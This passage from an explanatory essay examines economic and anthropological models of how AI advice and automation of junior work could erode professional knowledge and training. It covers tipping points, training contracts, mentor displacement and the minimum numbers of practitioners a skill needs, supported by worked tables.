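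This is the same kind of comparison as the one behind Battu's exponent. The dividing line of 4 depends on how knowledge goes out of date. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) sketches a simpler version in which general knowledge loses a fixed fraction each period. Halving the stock of knowledge then halves the effort needed to maintain it, so the dividing line falls to 2 if the rest of the model stays the same.

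In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, the dividing line also depends on how much less people contribute to general knowledge when they put in less effort. The line is 8 if a 1% fall in effort reduces contributions by 0.5%, and 2 if it reduces them by 2%. A field is therefore less fragile if its members keep publishing their insights even when they study less.

When the elasticity is below 4, the original model has one positive steady state, and any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up there. More accurate AI lowers this steady state but doesn't create a tipping point. When the elasticity is above 4, zero general knowledge is also a stable outcome, and a tipping point separates it from the higher steady state. More accurate AI lowers the higher state and raises the tipping point until the two meet at a critical accuracy. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge falls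 to zero from any starting point.

The following table is a new calculation from their equations. It sets v to 1 and assumes that general knowledge settles at 0.8 without AI, and that AI cuts the reward for learning by the same percentage at every level of general knowledge.

| Cut in reward | Knowledge settles at, elasticity 2 | Knowledge settles at, elasticity 6 | Tipping point, elasticity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
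| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0 | none |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0 | none |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0 | none |

With an elasticity of 6, the jump comes at a cut of about 12%, when the field still has a general knowledge of 0.39. With an elasticity of 2, there is no jump, but a 90% cut leaves almost no general knowledge. A country whose professions all have low elasticities could therefore lose most of its general knowledge without crossing a threshold.

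An elasticity of 6 would make a profession vulnerable to much more than AI. A 12% fall in what skilled judgement earns would destroy the field in the table, and a field that starts at 0.95 could withstand a cut of only about 30%. Professions have presumably survived pay cuts of that size, which suggests that their elasticities are lower or that something other than private reward keeps people learning. Kallel and El Louadi make a similar argument from history, noting that people wrongly feared writing, printing and calculators would cause knowledge to be lost. They add that this precedent is weaker for AI, because AI can replace the reasoning itself and not just the storage of its results.

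### What is known about the elasticity

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity, and no published estimate for professional learning seems to exist. Estimates for paid work are far below 4. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* finds an elasticity of about 0.1 for tasks in a fixed period, and reports that similar experiments found the same or less. But people can fill only so many envelopes in 20 minutes, however well they are paid, whereas someone deciding whether to spend five years learning a specialism can choose not to start, so the response could be much larger.

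Pay records are an unreliable substitute for experiments. *On the Elasticity of Effort for Piece Rates* used five months of payroll data from a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. Ordinary regressions gave a negative elasticity, which would mean that planters worked less hard when they were paid more per tree. The paper attributes this result to a flaw in the method, because a firm sets its rates partly according to how productive it expects the work to be.

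Researchers studying learning also have to separate ability from motivation. In *Productivity Versus Motivation in Adolescent Human Capital Production*, Cotton, Hickman and colleagues did this for schoolchildren with a field experiment in three districts. They distinguished how efficiently a pupil turns study into learning from how willing the pupil is to spend time studying. A comparable experiment with trainee doctors or engineers would come closer to what the model needs.

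Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams, firms or jurisdictions that adopt AI at different times. They would measure contributions to shared repositories and documentation, counting people who stop contributing separately from people who contribute less, because they expect those who stop to drive a collapse. The main difficulty is that people may have moved their reasoning to private chats instead of giving it up. This also makes it harder to interpret the fall in contributions to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. The short-run response may also differ from the long-run one as professional norms change.

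Their design estimates how effort responds to AI accuracy, so its result can't be compared directly with the threshold of 4, which concerns the response to reward. If the AI's advice and what a person knows about the case before studying it both have a precision of 1, an elasticity of 4 with respect to reward corresponds to only about 3 with respect to accuracy. A researcher who found 3 could therefore wrongly conclude that the field was safe.

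Institutions can lower the elasticity. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of medicine, where compulsory years of training keep effort from falling very low and the difficulty of advanced material keeps it from rising very high. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of their work, concludes that AI erodes collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training but doesn't eliminate it. Kallel and El Louadi add that liability, licensing and reputation give doctors, lawyers and engineers reasons to keep studying. These rules work only if trainees still do the learning themselves, so five years of required training has little effect on the elasticity if AI can do the coursework.

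### Why wider sharing helps only slowly

If more people pool what they learn, the same individual effort produces more general knowledge. In the model, wider sharing raises the healthy steady state, lowers the tipping point and raises the critical AI accuracy. It always improves welfare, so Acemoglu and colleagues recommend it without the reservations they have about AI advice.

But the critical accuracy rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share. Each additional unit of AI precision cuts the reward for learning by a roughly constant percentage, so the pool has to grow by a constant multiple to compensate. With an elasticity of 6, that multiple is about 20. A national profession of 5,000 that pools its knowledge with 100,000 practitioners worldwide can tolerate about one more unit of AI precision, and it would need a pool of two million to tolerate the next.

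AI can also help people share what they know, for example by helping a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that widens the pool as it becomes more accurate. General knowledge still approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit, unless the pool grows fast enough. For each unit of precision, the pool would have to grow at least 20-fold with an elasticity of 6, but growth of about 65% might be enough with an elasticity of 1. Better sharing therefore helps most where elasticity is low, in the professions that were already least likely to collapse.

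*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing specialised local aggregators of knowledge with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. A profession that gives up its own journals and registries for one general-purpose AI model may therefore lose some of the benefit of wider sharing.

### Two assumptions about knowledge

The assumption that context-specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge is a strong one. A mechanic who knows that a particular car starts if someone taps the starter motor can use that fact without understanding engines. If context-specific knowledge alone provides even 5% of the value of both kinds together, the tipping point disappears in the example with an elasticity of 6, rescaled so that knowledge still settles at 0.8 without AI. People then always have some reason to study, and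 their studying rebuilds general knowledge from any level.

AI can undo this protection. A 10% cut in the reward is enough to bring the tipping point back, and general knowledge falls to nearly nothing at a cut of about 15%, compared with a cut of 12% in the original example. The assumption therefore greatly affects whether a field can recover without AI, but only slightly affects how much AI it can withstand.

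In the baseline model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. This is no longer true in fields where people or machines can check results easily. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. They argue that if AI adds enough, general knowledge could rise as AI becomes more accurate, even though people study less.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this by adding *synthetic data*, information that AI generates without human effort, to their model. Synthetic data adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period, so zero is no longer a steady state and the worst outcome is a low but positive level. It also increases human effort, because people gain more from studying a case when general knowledge is better. More accurate advice still lowers both general knowledge and effort, and a community may fall from a high level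 of knowledge to a low one.

In all these versions, each new group starts with the existing general knowledge without having to learn it, whereas real trainees need years to absorb their profession's knowledge. An AI-generated proof or protein structure helps an overseer only after the overseer has learned enough to use it, so synthetic data probably protects a society's stock of results better than its oversight capacity.

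### The proposal to limit AI accuracy

Welfare in the model first rises with AI accuracy and then falls, because better advice adds less and less while the damage to general knowledge grows. In some cases, any AI advice lowers long-run welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore examine a regulator who can add random noise to the advice. When the elasticity is above 4, the best policy they find is to suspend all AI advice until people have rebuilt general knowledge, then allow it with a permanent limit on accuracy. A community that already has enough general knowledge can skip the suspension.

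The suspension works only if general knowledge is still above the tipping point that applies without AI. In the table with an elasticity of 6, a field with general knowledge at 0.15 would recover under a suspension, but a field at 0.05 would continue to decline. The policy is also optimal only by a measure of average welfare over an infinite future, which gives no weight to the years of suspension. A government that had to justify ten years without AI advice in hospitals would have to consider welfare during those years too.

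The permanent limit leaves little room for error. When sharing is very wide, the best accuracy is the critical accuracy, at which knowledge collapses, divided by (1 + 1/elasticity). For any elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is therefore between 80% and 100% of the critical accuracy. A regulator who doesn't know the elasticity could easily set the limit above the critical accuracy.

Kallel and El Louadi consider a general limit politically infeasible because no developer gains from making its product worse, countries that lead in AI have little reason to agree to a limit, and accuracy has too many dimensions for inspectors to verify easily. They consider rules within particular professions more feasible, and some professions already restrict how their members give advice. They prefer to strengthen the institutions that check and pool human knowledge, which a country can do alone. In *Discussion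 of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer also favours such institutions and argues that markets now reward private prediction much more than verification.

### What a restraining minority can preserve

Everyone in the model is alike, so everyone cuts back on learning together. Under partial restraint, some people do not cut back. The calculations below follow from the equation for general knowledge but do not appear in the paper.

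Suppose the institutions that hold back add a fixed amount a to general knowledge each period, whatever the reward, and nobody else adds anything. With v at 1, the equation becomes

1/X_next = 1/(X + a) + 1

Starting from zero, the next group inherits a/(1 + a), which is positive, so zero is no longer a steady state. Setting X_next equal to X gives X² + aX − a = 0, and general knowledge settles at

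X = (−a + √(a² + 4a)) / 2

General knowledge is 0.095 when a is 0.01 and 0.618 when a is 1. The first contributors add the most, since raising a from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.095, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds less than 0.002. The model measures usefulness as the chance that the community's best estimate is close enough to the truth to act on. That chance is 24% when a is 0.01 and 57% when a is 1, so a hundred times the contribution makes general knowledge only about 2.4 times as useful.

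This result depends on whether institutions that restrain their AI use keep learning as much as before. If they merely refuse AI, their staff still have less reason to study as general knowledge declines. The next table compares these two kinds of restraint. Everyone shares one pool of general knowledge. Without AI, all institutions together add 3.2 to it and it settles at 0.8, as before. Institutions that use AI add nothing.

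| Share of institutions holding back | Fixed amount of learning | Free choice, elasticity 2 | Free choice, elasticity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |

If people choose freely how much to learn and the elasticity is 6, general knowledge collapses when the human-run share of the field falls below about 46%. Institutions covering only 30% of the field therefore preserve none of it by refusing AI alone. If they also require their staff to keep learning as before, they preserve about three quarters of it. Requiring a minimum amount of learning is safer than only banning AI, because it works whatever the elasticity is.

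General knowledge holds up so well in the second column because any number of people can use it without reducing it. Experts, however, have limited time. If 10% of institutions hold back, the field keeps more than half its general knowledge but only a tenth of its practising experts, who may be far too few to check the other institutions' AI work.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, makes the same objection to assuming identical agents, but without algebra. Robbins draws on evolutionary anthropology research about women past childbearing age, who use decades of experience to help their families survive. Robbins argues that every field has people like this, who maintain knowledge for the sake of those who depend on them rather than to benefit their own next decision. Even a small group of them would remove the zero-knowledge steady state. Robbins proposes creating posts in medicine,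 law, engineering and education for senior practitioners who would audit AI output over long periods and use the errors they find to improve standards.

Such posts would provide the fixed contribution a as long as there are senior practitioners to fill them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each person lives for a single period, so it can't show where the next generation of seniors comes from. If good advice discourages today's juniors from learning, or if they lose their posts to machines as in Ide's model, the contribution ends after one more career.

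## Testing whether training juniors still pays

Senior practitioners start out in junior jobs, and most firms offer those jobs because juniors' work covers the cost of employing them. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano notes that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The associate accepts less pay than that work would justify in return for learning the profession. This bargain fails if AI reviews the contracts for almost nothing.

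A firm could pay for the training itself, but the economist Gary Becker explained why it usually doesn't. Workers who leave take their skills with them, so if those skills are useful at many firms, a rival that trained nobody can hire them away with a higher salary. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, whom Ide cites, saw this at a Fortune 500 company. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other employers were then more likely to hire them away. Routine work avoided this problem because it let the firm recover its training costs before the junior could leave.

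Garicano also describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill a person needs to supervise AI instead of competing with it. This threshold applies to individuals and is not a point at which a profession collapses. But it rises whenever AI improves, so juniors need more skill before they can supervise AI, while the paid work that used to support them as they learned disappears.

### Why a training contract depends on the number e

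Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when a senior still profits from taking on a junior. Their answer depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e (about 2.718), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI, and its length is fixed. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

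The role of e follows from the apprenticeship model the two economists published in 2017. The version below is a simplified reconstruction that adds AI as a minimum level a junior must reach to be useful. The junior has no money, can't make a binding promise to pay later, and may leave at any time. The senior therefore teaches gradually and always holds back enough to make staying worthwhile.

Suppose a graduate produces $100,000 a year, and the senior and junior both discount the future at 10% a year. A junior with one year of unpaid training left can leave now or wait a year to earn the full $100,000 a year. Waiting is worth as much as leaving now with skills that earn about $90,500 a year, so if the senior has taught more than that by then, the junior will leave. With ten years left, the limit is $36,800. The junior's output therefore grows at 10% a year and reaches $100,000 on the last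 day of training.

Because output grows at the same rate at which the senior discounts it, every year of training is worth the same in today's money, namely the junior's starting output. If training lasts T years and the discount rate is r, the senior's profit is

T × $100,000 × e^(−rT)

At a discount rate r of 10%, an extra year of training adds a year of output but lowers the starting output by about a tenth. The senior gains from lengthening the training until it lasts ten years, or 1/r, because until then the extra year adds more to total output than the lower start takes away. Output grows at a continuous 10% a year, so over ten years it multiplies by e, or about 2.7. At a discount rate of 5%, training would last 20 years and output would again multiply by e. In the contract that suits the senior best, a graduate therefore always produces e times as much as a beginner.

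AI doesn't change this contract as long as it can do less than the beginner. If it outperforms only people who produce less than $25,000 a year, the ratio is 4, and the senior would have started the junior at $36,800 anyway. If it outperforms everyone below $60,000, the ratio is 1.67. The junior must then start at $60,000, and the remaining knowledge takes only ln(1.67)/0.1, or about 5.1 years, to sell.

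| AI outperforms anyone producing less than | Ratio | Years of training | Senior's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.0 | 10 | $368,000 |
| $60,000 | 1.67 | 5.1 | $306,000 |
| $80,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 | $179,000 |
| $90,000 | 1.11 | 1.1 | $95,000 |

AI begins to cut into training when the ratio falls to e, but training doesn't end there. The senior still makes some profit at any ratio above 1, and stops taking on juniors only when that profit no longer covers the cost of recruiting and settling them in. If this costs $150,000 per junior, training stops at a ratio of about 1.2, but the cost differs between firms. It probably rises as AI improves, since somebody has to bring the junior up to the AI's level before the junior is worth anything.

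AI can also make graduates more productive. If it outperforms everyone who produces less than $60,000 but doubles a graduate's output to $200,000, the ratio of the two figures is 3.3, training returns to ten years, and the senior earns $736,000. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Rayo describes a race between these two effects, with the first raising the floor of an apprenticeship and the second raising its ceiling.

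The result of the test can depend on which ratio is used. An earlier version by Garicano and Rayo divided the graduate's AI-assisted output by what AI produces alone, and Kellogg Insight describes the ratio the same way. Suppose a graduate with AI produces $300,000, AI alone produces $100,000, and the least skilled novice who can outperform AI alone produces $120,000. The firm would pass under the older definition, which gives a ratio of 3, but fail under the current one, which gives 2.5.

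The reconstruction also favors juniors by counting their whole output as revenue. A firm that can get $25,000 of work from AI for free may count only what the junior adds to that. In that case, the senior's profit has already fallen by about 40% at a ratio of 4, which is well above e.

### How growth slows when juniors move to weaker mentors

Garicano and Rayo study one senior and one junior, while Ide models a whole economy in which everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Novices end up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for, so they compete to work for the most skilled experts and accept low or even zero pay. Every expert who produces anything needs several novices for the tasks that machines can't do. If each needs eight, the most skilled eighth of experts employ all the novices and train the whole next generation. Average skill therefore rises with each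 generation, which is the source of the model's economic growth.

When machines take over some junior tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The displaced novices go to weaker experts who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone, so they learn less and later teach less. The number of junior posts stays the same, so a ministry couldn't detect this decline in learning by counting trainees.

There is some evidence that the first job matters this much. Ide cites work by Oyer, who found that economists entering a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and that this had lasting effects on their research. But nobody has yet traced where the juniors displaced by AI go, and Ide has only press reports for that part of the mechanism.

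If each expert trains n novices, output grows by a factor of n^θ per generation, where θ is larger the further the best experts stand above the rest. Annual growth is then proportional to the logarithm of n. Suppose n is 8 and the economy grows by 2% a year. Automating 30% of novices' tasks lowers n to 5.6, and growth falls to

2% × ln(5.6) / ln(8) = 1.66%

Annual growth falls by about 0.34 percentage points. After 30 years, output would be about 10% lower than with the old growth rate, not counting what the machines themselves add. In a September 2025 version of the paper, Ide used a different formula and estimated a loss of about 0.35 points for the United States at the same level of automation.

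The size of the loss depends heavily on how many novices each expert trains at the start. The figures below are new calculations using the current formula, with growth of 2% a year before automation.

| Novices per expert | Growth, 30% of junior tasks automated | Growth, 60% automated | Growth ends when automation reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.66% | 1.12% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 1.49% | 0.68% | 75% |
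| 2 | 0.97% | training can't replace experts | 50% |

If experts take on fewer than one novice each on average, some novices find no mentor and learn nothing, and the number of skilled people shrinks with each generation. For example, if each expert would otherwise take on two novices but 60% of the novices' tasks are automated, each expert trains 0.8 successors. The skilled population then falls to 80% of its original size after one generation and 33% after five. Ide shows that output then falls towards zero. One novice per expert is therefore a collapse threshold, but the collapse takes many decades.

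The September 2025 version names the possible long-run outcomes. In *full learning*, every novice learns from an expert. In *constrained learning*, only some do, but knowledge still grows. In *learning breakdown*, too few do, and knowledge stops growing. The outcome depends on how many novices find a place and how much knowledge comes from other sources. The estimate of 0.35 points describes a gradual loss. It rests on parameter values at which other sources would keep knowledge growing even if no novice learned from an expert, so breakdown could not occur at any level of automation.

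A gradual loss can still be hard to stop because the gains come first. In an example from the 2026 version, each expert starts with 1.7 novices and machines replace 0.5 of them. Output immediately jumps by about 68%. It stays above its old path for about three periods, then falls below it permanently. Three periods would be 30 years if each lasts ten, as the discount rate suggests. Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast.

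AI might also make up for the missing mentors. The September 2025 version considers AI assistants, or co-pilots, that give expert-like help to people who failed to learn early in their careers. These assistants recover part of the lost output, but they also give juniors less reason to learn, since juniors can rely on the assistants later. An assistant that teaches judgement, for example by guiding a junior through many cases, would add to oversight capacity, whereas one that supplies the judgement itself keeps output up without adding anyone who could check the assistant. Ide's 2026 version leaves open whether AI will mostly teach judgement or supply it.

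### Whether either model gives a critical human-run share

Garicano and Rayo's threshold applies to a single contract and doesn't depend on how many other firms train juniors, so their model gives no critical human-run share. If all firms in a profession face the same AI and have similar costs, they may all stop training within a few years, which would look like a collapse. But partial restraint would still help in proportion to the number of juniors trained. When AI outperforms everyone below $90,000, a firm in the example loses about $55,000 on each junior it trains, and the profession gains a graduate regardless of how many other firms have stopped training.

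A shortage of graduates could lead some firms to resume training juniors, because graduates would command higher fees and their output would be worth more relative to a novice's. But this correction would take at least as long as the training itself, and it would require seniors who can still teach.

Ide's model does imply a critical share. Each expert must train at least one successor, so if there are n novices per expert at the start, people must keep at least 1/n of the junior tasks. That is 12.5% if n is 8 and 50% if n is 2, so the critical share is not universal, and neither is the 40% in the example with one training school.

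A small extension of Ide's model shows that, under partial restraint, the result also depends on where newly trained experts go to work. Suppose a profession has 100 experts, and 10% of firms keep all their junior work while the rest automate all of theirs. The 10 experts in the restraining firms train eight novices each, 80 in all. If these 80 spread evenly over all firms, only eight work where they can teach, so the next generation has 64 experts and the profession keeps shrinking until it dies out. If the restraining firms keep 10 of the 80, they can train another 80 in every generation, and the profession settles at that size.

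Becker's problem thus determines whether a small group of restraining firms can keep a profession going. The profession survives if these firms lose 70 of the 80 people they train, but not if they lose 72. A firm that trains for the whole profession may find it cheaper to pay its own teachers well than to try to stop graduates from leaving.

Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find a sharper divide. In their model, people learn by doing tasks, and how fast they learn depends on how many tasks firms across the economy leave to workers. No single firm is large enough to affect the speed of learning, so all firms ignore it. Where the capacity for learning on the job is low, the economy has only one long-run outcome. Where it is high, the economy has two at the same technology and price, one with limited automation and fast learning and the other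 with extensive automation and little or no learning.

Cheaper technology improves the first outcome, because managers use it to create more work from which juniors can learn. It makes the second worse, until firms automate all entry-level work and learning stops, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Firms earn roughly the same profits in both outcomes, so they have little reason to organise a way out of the trap, and workers bear nearly all of the loss. Either outcome can occur, depending on which one people coordinate on, and the paper's introduction and main results don't express this as a human-run share. But restraint would again be a threshold good, because one firm that leaves more tasks to its juniors changes almost nothing.

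### The objection that firms will create new junior work

New technology has often created work for beginners. Autor and colleagues, whom Ide cites, estimate that 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles introduced since 1940. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to standardise and formulas to audit.

Ide's model supports the objection up to a point. If the best experts need more novices for new tasks, more people learn from them and growth speeds up. In the example with eight novices per expert, a ninth would raise growth from 2% to about 2.1% a year. But experts keep adopting such a technology only if novices do the new tasks sufficiently better than machines did the old ones. In Ide's illustration, the novices are twice as productive. If a general-purpose AI soon learned the new tasks too, this condition would be hard to meet.

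New work also has to teach the right things. Someone who audits a formula learns how a financial model can go wrong, but someone who clicks to approve AI drafts may learn very little. In an extension of Ide's model, automating junior tasks that involve no real contact with the expert raises output without weakening the training of successors. A profession that wants to keep training successors could start by finding out which junior tasks teach anything and automating those that don't, such as formatting and filing.

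Experts may also use the time they save to take on more projects and more juniors. In Ide's model, this can outweigh the displacement if machines need much less supervision than novices. It can't if the machines are only slightly better than the novices they replace, or if supervising the remaining novices takes up most of the expert's time. Ide thinks the early data on junior hiring look more like displacement.

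### Who could pay for training

If juniors' work no longer covers the cost of training them, someone must make up the difference. Trainees could do it by accepting lower pay for some years after they qualify, one of the options in Rayo's interview with Kellogg Insight. But this requires a promise that binds them to the firm, and the lack of such promises created the problem. Loans shift the cost to the trainee's future income, and grants shift it to the taxpayer. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Silicon Continent also proposes that competing firms form consortia to train people jointly. A consortium addresses Becker's problem most directly, since the rivals who might hire a graduate have already paid their share. It works less well if the firms most inclined to poach stay out.

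Ide suggests subsidising junior posts that give access to good mentors, and publicly supporting apprenticeships or residencies like those doctors complete. A flat payment per trainee could fill many posts under weak mentors, and in Ide's model the quality of mentors suffers first. Ide also lists taxes or limits on some uses of entry-level automation tools. Afrouzi and colleagues warn against taxing the technology as a whole, because managers also use it to create new work. They would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise spending on new tasks at the same rate. That rate should be highest when the economy is close to the trap.

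Rayo sees more promise in universities that bring students above the AI's level before they start work. In the simplified contract, this lowers the firm's cost of settling a junior in but leaves the senior with less knowledge to sell. If AI outperforms everyone below $60,000 and graduates arrive at $80,000, the senior's profit before those costs falls from $306,000 to $179,000. Society may still gain, because less of the training depends on the firm. But universities would have to keep raising their target as AI improved, and much tacit knowledge is hard to teach in lectures.

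Simulation could supply some of the practice without an employer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a move from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", in which AI generates realistic exercises fitted to each learner. It predicts that these will be far more efficient than traditional education or chance experience at work. How much they can achieve depends on the field. The paper treats expertise as mostly theory in theoretical physics and mostly practice in entrepreneurship, and a simulator can replace practice only if it reproduces it faithfully. Simulation also leaves open who would pay, since the novices in Ide's model could afford neither a mentor nor a simulator.

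Old cases may be a cheaper source of practice. *The Capability Transfer* points out that historians train on decisions whose outcomes have been known for centuries, by reconstructing how each decision looked at the time. A hospital could use its archive of scans the same way, asking trainees for a diagnosis before telling them what the patient had.

The same paper proposes "frontier apprenticeship", in which a firm gives juniors a share of the work that AI can't yet do and lets them do it unaided. This lowers the quality of the firm's work today. The paper's model probably overstates this loss for work just beyond the AI's reach, because it treats help with producing and help with learning as the same thing, when the two can differ. The paper cites an AI tool that was restricted so that it withheld solutions and required students to show their own working. Students performed more than twice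 as well with the tool, and their performance without it did not suffer. A firm could adopt such a restriction for its juniors at little expense, but the juniors would still need seniors who practise the work themselves and have time to correct them.

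## Estimating how many practitioners a skill needs to survive

The number of such seniors a profession needs depends partly on how well juniors can copy them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich worked out a minimum number for toolmakers in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), which tries to explain why Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland about 10,000 years earlier. Henrich argues that this left the islanders with too few people to learn from, so over thousands of years they lost the crafts that were hardest to copy.

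### Why imperfect copying requires a minimum number

In the model, each new generation tries to copy the best practitioner of the last one, and most copies are worse than the original. A larger group helps because its best member is likely to be further above the average.

Suppose people's scores in a craft follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, and that its spread β is 10 points. In a group of N people, the best one scores on average β × ln(N) above the mean, which is 46 points in a group of 100. The most common copy falls short of the best practitioner by an amount α, say 60 points. A few lucky copies raise the average, so the mean shortfall is only α − 0.577β, or 54 points. The group of 100 therefore loses about 8 points per generation, because a lead of 46 points doesn't make up for a shortfall of 54. In general, mean skill changes each generation by

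β × ln(N) − (α − 0.577β)

Setting this to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. A skill with a ratio of 6 needs about 230 people, and one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670. The last two columns below show what share of a profession must keep practising to reach the critical number, for the baseline profession of 30,000 and for one of 3,000.

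| Ratio α/β | Critical number | Share of 30,000 | Share of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 7 | 620 | 2% | 21% |
| 8 | 1,670 | 6% | 56% |
| 9 | 4,550 | 15% | more than all of them |

Raising the ratio by one multiplies the critical number by about 2.7. If we know only that a skill's ratio is between 7 and 9, the critical number could be anywhere from 620 to 4,550 people.

The amount of skill lost also depends on the shape of the curve. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), by the philosopher Krist Vaesen, replaced Henrich's Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve and found that a shrinking population still loses some skill, but less. Cutting a group from 10,000 people to 1,000 reduces the best practitioner's lead over the average by 25% with the Gumbel distribution and by about 16% with the bell curve.

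### What happens below the critical number

Henrich's critical number, like a staffing minimum, is an absolute number of people, but he derives it from how badly people copy one another. Planners who set a minimum workforce for submarine design base it on the work that the staff must do.

A group just below its critical number loses skill slowly. In the example with a ratio of 6, a group of 200 would lose about 1.2 points per generation, while a practitioner typically differs from the average by about 13 points. If a professional generation lasts 30 years, an examining board would probably not notice the loss. The Tasmanian decline was also slow. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

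Henrich expects a shrinking group to keep some skill by falling back on simpler techniques until it reaches ones that its numbers can sustain. The Tasmanians still made throwing clubs and one-piece spears, and their stone tools improved. By the formula, a group of N people can sustain skills with a ratio of up to ln(N) + 0.577, which is 9.8 for 10,000 people, 7.5 for 1,000 and 5.2 for 100. A shrinking profession would thus lose its skills one after another, starting with the hardest. Each skill has its own threshold, so there is no single threshold for the profession as a whole. Losing the hardest skills first would be bad for oversight, because AI will probably handle the easy cases well and people will need overseers mostly for the hard ones.

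The model has no tipping point in expertise, because the change in skill depends on the number of learners, not on how much skill they have left. If the group grows back above the critical number, its skill starts to improve from whatever level it has reached. Henrich retells a possible example that W. H. R. Rivers published in 1912. The people of the Banks Islands in the Pacific lost the craft of making canoes and went without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island had begun to relearn it, though their canoes were cruder than the old ones. In a group that stays below the critical number, a gifted member may rediscover a lost technique, but others copy it too poorly for it to last.

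When a profession is specialised, the minimum number of practitioners each skill needs can translate into a critical human-run share for the whole profession. Suppose the profession of 30,000 consists of 60 specialisms with 500 people each, and each specialism depends on a skill with a ratio of 6. Every specialism is safe at full strength, but the skills start to decline if the human-run share falls below about 45%. At a share of 30%, each specialism has only 150 practitioners, so all 60 skills decline even though the profession still has 9,000 practitioners. Merging specialisms would give each skill more practitioners, but they would practise each skill less often and probably copy it less well.

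### Experiments on group size

Several teams have tested the mechanism in the laboratory. In an experiment led by Maxime Derex, 366 male students played a game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 (*Bigger groups make better tools*, Science News Explores). All groups were first shown how to make a simple arrowhead and a fishing net, which was harder to make but earned more. They could then make either one over 15 rounds. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), which Derex co-wrote with Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports that small groups were much more likely to switch to the simple tool and lose the ability to make the complex one.

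Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The result depends on the measure. A group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include at least one person who can still make the net, even if each player's chance is the same. Each player's chance of using the complex tool rose with group size, but the increase was not statistically significant. One remaining expert may be enough for a skill to survive, but the proportion of people who still have the skill matters more for checking AI work across a whole country.

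*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes work by Muthukrishna and colleagues using chains of learners, in which each generation taught the next tasks such as tying complex knots. In some chains, one newcomer learned from one predecessor. In others, five newcomers could learn from five predecessors, and these chains did markedly better. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) gave people jigsaw puzzles that the previous generation had partly solved. Successive generations placed more pieces when each person saw three such puzzles, but not when each saw only one.

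Later results are less favourable. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations only with one predecessor, and the improvement was about the same as for people who practised alone. The paper suggests that seeing more planes may have overloaded participants' working memory. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues write in their *Reply to Martens* (2019) that larger populations may still help when other conditions are present. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) found that individuals who kept practising the same task greatly outperformed groups when the total time spent was equal.

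The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Anyone can improve a paper plane by throwing it and trying again, but few people would work out a complex knot on their own. Henrich's model is about skills like the knot, and Henrich and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment that found no effect of group size. For professions, this suggests that the number of practitioners matters least where they get quick and clear feedback. It would matter more for radiologists who learn months later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right.

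None of these experiments gives a critical number for a profession. They lasted minutes or hours, and Derex's largest groups had 16 people.

### The dispute over Tasmania and other societies

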